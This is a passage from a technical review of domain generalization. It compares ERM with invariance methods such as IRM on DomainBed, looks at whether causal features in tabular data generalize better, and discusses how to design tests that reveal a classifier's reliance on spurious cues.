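| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Under every rule, no method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point. ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on all four data sets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison, for example 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect ERM's higher scores came from a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that competing methods might gain from the same changes.

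Colored MNIST shows why the selection rule matters. When the domain with reversed colours is the target, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the pooled source images, and the digit does so for 75%. Selecting by source validation accuracy therefore favours a network that follows colour, even if IRM has found an invariant one with some other setting. When either of the other domains is the target, the colcorrelations in the two source domains nearly cancel out, so ERM gains little from using colour. Perfect ERM training would give target accuracies of 75%, 75% and 10%, an average of 53%, which is close to the measured 52.0%.

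With oracle selection, IRM led ERM by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST but trailed it by nearly two points across the other six data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven where the domain influences the relation between image and label. In the others, mostly the images change. If the source domains cover the relevant images, an unrestricted model with enough data should do well under ERM, so invariance methods had little opportunity to help on these data sets.

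It is also unclear how much better any method could have done. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why a network trained only on photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and they suggest that anyone who needed a cartoon classifier would label a few cartoons.

### Later comparisons

In 2025, Vuong and colleagues still found that invariance methods had no consistent advantage over ERM under fair selection rules. They contrast these methods with ensembles, which combine several models. One example is SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many points in training and beats ERM by a large margin. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used pretrained networks, fine-tuning ResNet-50 models on every data set except the two based on MNIST.

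Vuong and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information about the core features a representation retains. A predictor can be optimal in every domain only if its representation keeps all of that information. A penalty that forces the features to look alike across domains can remove some of it along with the spurious features. For example, if one source domain contains mostly adult cows and another mostly calves, matching the feature distributions would tend to erase information about age. In an ensemble, it is more likely that at least one member has learned each useful feature. This is a plausible explanation of the benchmark results, but it also implies that ensembles keep shortcuts, so a good average score for an ensemble is not evidence of invariance.

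### Causal features in tabular data

It is hard to tell which features a network uses in images. In tabular data about people, each feature has a name, so a researcher can leave out the ones that do not cause the label. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups, and the model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes.

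They sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. For diabetes, these features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A wider group of "arguably causal" features also included those that could plausibly both affect the label and be affected by it, such as obesity, since diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain. They counted a feature as anticausal if the label almost certainly affects it, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task.

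| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | None |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | None |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, for the main comparison and tuned them on source data only. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the source and target domains, up to statistical error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with the causal features came last. The size of the differences varied a lot between tasks. The plot of target accuracies spans about one percentage point for diabetes and about twenty for income.

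In seven of the 16 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the source domain to the target domain when models used all the features than when they used only the causal ones. The drop was smaller with causal features in only one task, hospital mortality, and there the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. A supporter of causal features might have expected them to lower accuracy in the source domain but reduce the drop in the target domain. Causal features often contained too little information to be useful, and in seven tasks the models that used them did little more than predict the majority label.

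Most surprisingly, adding the anticausal features to the causal ones raised target accuracy in all five tasks. On their own, the anticausal features were no better than a constant guess in the source domain, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the target domain.

On the eight tasks with enough source domains, IRM and four similar methods designed to find invariant relations never improved on ordinary models with the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes in the data usually returned none. Invariant causal prediction, the procedure of Peters and colleagues, found candidate causes in one of six tasks. Another algorithm identified the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment, though the causation probably runs the other way.

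Nastl and Hardt also tested whether their result depended on how they had classified the features. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. The only exceptions came from a task about whether a student answers a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in the target domain. These exceptions do not favour causal features either, because that skill is among the clearest causes in the study.

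### Doubtful causes and mild shifts

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the features Nastl and Hardt classified as causal were often not stable. They looked at three of the tasks where models using all features had the largest advantage. Some of the causal features were among those whose relation to the label changed most, including place of birth and race in the income task and age in a task about public health insurance. For many of the features not classified as causal, this relation hardly changed. In such data, a model that uses all features gains reliable information and loses little.

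They conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or hidden variables affected both the features and the label. Missing causes would also be enough to produce this pattern. Under the theory, the relation is guaranteed to be stable only between the label and all its direct causes, and surveys rarely record all of them. Nastl and Hardt's checks with single features cannot rule this out, because choosing among the recorded features cannot recover an unmeasured cause.

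This objection defends the theory but implies that it is somewhat less useful. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not contradict the theory, but say that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in this kind of data. They add that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee, but much less in California.

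Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation to show when causal features win. The label is

$$y = a x + s\, b^\top r + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ contains the others, and $s$ controls their effect. Training data have $s = 1$. If $s$ stays at 1 in the target domain, a regression on all the features does better, and if $s$ becomes $-1$, a regression on $x$ alone does better.

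The point between these extremes where the two regressions have equal error is easy to calculate if all the features are independent with mean zero and variance one, and the noise also has variance one. The regression on all features then has a target error of $1 + (1-s)^2\lVert b\rVert^2$, and the regression on $x$ alone has $1 + s^2\lVert b\rVert^2$. These are equal at $s = 0.5$, so leaving out the other features is better only if they lose more than half their effect. However, the equation makes $r$ an input to $y$, so the simulation shows the value of leaving out unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

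A feature can also be stable without being causal. Symptoms are effects of an illness, but doctors would diagnose poorly without them, and many symptoms mean much the same in every hospital. Machlanski and colleagues add that noisy measurements can make a cause less useful for prediction than a well-measured effect.

Nastl and Hardt offer another explanation for the success of ordinary models. If every domain is a reweighting of the same possible examples, then the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the input, which is the covariate shift discussed earlier, but not if they also depend on the label. In the label-copy example, the source and target domains contain the same combinations of input and label in different proportions, yet the best classifier reverses.

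### When a few target labels are available

People who use a model in a new domain can often label a few examples there. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask whether causal knowledge still helps when these labels are available. They study linear regression with $n_P$ labelled source examples and far fewer labelled target examples, $n_Q$. They represent causal knowledge as a list of feature sets that might be invariant, and train one candidate predictor on the source data for each set.

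Their main example has two causes of the label and two effects:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4$$

Every noise term has variance 1. In the target domain, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each shifted by $t$, but the relation between $X_4$ and $Y$ stays the same. Predicting from the causes alone therefore gives an error of 1 for every $t$. Adding the stable effect $X_4$ provides a second, independent measurement of $Y$ and halves the error to $1/2$. Adding $X_3$ provides a third measurement but shifts the average prediction by $t/3$, so the error becomes $1/3 + t^2/9$.

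| Features used | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only: $X_1, X_2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best invariant set: $X_1, X_2, X_4$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using all the features is best up to a shift of about 1.22, and it beats using only the causes up to 2.45. Nastl and Hardt's results would make sense if their domains were in this range. The middle row shows that restricting a model to causes can be needlessly strict even when the shift is large.

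Source data may not be enough to identify the best feature set. Suppose only $X_1$ shifts between two source domains. Every set that contains $X_1$ then passes a test for invariance across the sources. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the intersection of these sets, $X_1$, and the resulting predictor's target error grows without limit as $t$ increases. According to Kostin and colleagues, IRM ends up with the ordinary all-feature model in this case.

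Labelled target examples can distinguish the candidates. The method of Kostin and colleagues first fits a regression on half of the target examples and discards every candidate that lies too far from it. If none is left, it returns the target regression. Otherwise, it uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates, discards those that lie too far from the combination, and repeats. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, its excess error over the best linear predictor for the target is at most

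$$\min\left\{ C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\alpha)}{n_Q},\;\; \epsilon^* + \Delta_{\max} + 3\,r(n_P) \right\}$$

The first term is the error that a regression on $d$ features would achieve using only the target examples, so the method never does much worse than one that ignores the source data. In the second term, $\epsilon^*$ is the excess error of the best candidate, $r(n_P)$ is the uncertainty from finite source data, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap between the best candidate and any other candidate that the method might fail to rule out.

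When source data is plentiful and the best candidate is very good, ruling out the others takes on the order of $\log M/\Delta$ target examples, where $M$ is the number of candidates that survive the first step and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. The bound also requires at least on the order of $d\log d$ examples, however good the candidates are. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples can take on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ examples. For a gap of 0.05, that is 400 instead of 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

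A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on $1/\Delta$ is unavoidable. With two candidates and fewer than about $1/\Delta$ target examples, every algorithm will in some cases have an excess error of at least $\Delta/8$ with constant probability, however much source data it has. A wrong choice does little harm when the gap is small, so the bound matters most at intermediate shifts.

Simulations of the four-feature example show the same pattern. At small shifts, the method used all the features, and at large shifts it switched to the best invariant set. At intermediate shifts, four target examples were too few to rule out all the bad candidates, and the error rose above that of the invariant set, especially when there were many candidates. Eight examples reduced this problem. At large shifts, the method found the best invariant set even when the candidates included every possible subset,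 a list that requires no causal knowledge. Causal knowledge therefore helped most at intermediate shifts with very few labels, although it was the invariant relation that made the source data useful.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the method on a light tunnel, a physical device with known causal structure in which experimenters can intervene on lamps, filters and sensors. They trained on three domains with 10,000 examples each and tested on a new intervention that caused a strong shift. The ordinary source model had the largest error, followed by anchor regression, which protects against limited shifts, then invariant causal prediction. The new method had low error with few target labels, and it began to outperform simple selection as the number of labels grew. For this test they chose the method's two thresholds by a rule of thumb that the theorem does not cover.

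Another experiment used gene activity measurements, where hidden variables are common. No set of genes passed the test for invariance across the sources, so the researchers gave the method all 512 subsets of nine genes. The experiment can therefore show the benefit of combining source models with target labels, but not the benefit of causal knowledge.

### Source accuracy as a guide to target accuracy

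Without target labels, people usually choose the model with the best source accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) supports this habit, reporting a strong positive correlation between source and target accuracy across models. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2022) reports cases where the correlation is negative.

Both patterns can occur with the same models. In the label-copy example, a classifier could follow the cue on a share $w$ of inputs, chosen at random, and the core feature on the rest. Its source accuracy would be $0.75 + 0.15w$. If the cue is right with probability $q$ in the target domain, its target accuracy would be $0.75 + (q - 0.75)\,w$.

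| Share of inputs on which the classifier follows the cue | Source accuracy | Target accuracy, cue right 80% | Target accuracy, cue right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10% |

In the mild target domain, the classifier that relies most on the shortcut does best on both measures. In the reversed domain, each extra point of source accuracy comes with a drop of more than four points in target accuracy. Models can also differ in general skill, such as how well they recognise blurred animals. Skill raises both accuracies, so the two can be positively correlated across a mix of good and bad models even if some of the models use a harmful shortcut.

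*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that a benchmark may not test for shortcuts if source and target accuracy have a strong positive correlation. On such a benchmark, a method that gives up source accuracy to become invariant will tend to score lower than an unconstrained one, even if it succeeds in becoming invariant. This could also explain the DomainBed and tabular results, but confirming it would require measuring the correlation on each data set.

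However, the correlation can be positive even when the cue is harmful. In the core-copy example, following $AB$ gives 75% accuracy in both domains, while following the cue gives 70% in the source domain and 30% in the target. The shortcut is the worse rule in both domains, so the correlation is positive even though the cue reverses. Such a benchmark penalises shortcuts, but better ERM training is enough to avoid them.

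### What a test has to vary

A test for shortcuts has to change the cue while the core feature stays the same. With images, this could be the same cow shown on grass, sand and snow, with the model's outputs compared. Comparing probabilities as well as predicted classes will reveal a cue that changes the model's confidence but not its predicted class. The test must then change the animal while the background stays the same, because a model that gives the same answer to every image would pass the first comparison.

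If the test uses existing photographs instead of edited ones, it needs enough examples of every combination of label and cue. If a cue is wrong 1% of the time, 10,000 images include about 100 exceptions, and an accuracy near 50% on those has a standard error of five percentage points. Getting all of the exceptions wrong, rather than all of them right, would lower overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

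The cue's reliability should also vary across the test domains, from its source value through no correlation to a full reversal. In the label-copy example, testing only on a domain where the cue is right 80% of the time would favour the shortcut, while testing only on one where it is right 10% of the time would favour the invariant predictor. Results at several levels show where one predictor starts to outperform the other, so people can compare that point with the shifts they expect.

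Even a test that fully reverses the correlation between the cue and the label can miss a classifier's dependence on the cue. The linear classifier that gave a binary cue half the weight of the core feature would pass at every level of correlation and fail only on larger cue values. Tests therefore also need to combine familiar core features with cue values absent from training, such as a familiar animal in an unfamiliar landscape. If the animal is also new, the landscape may not be the cause of a wrong answer.
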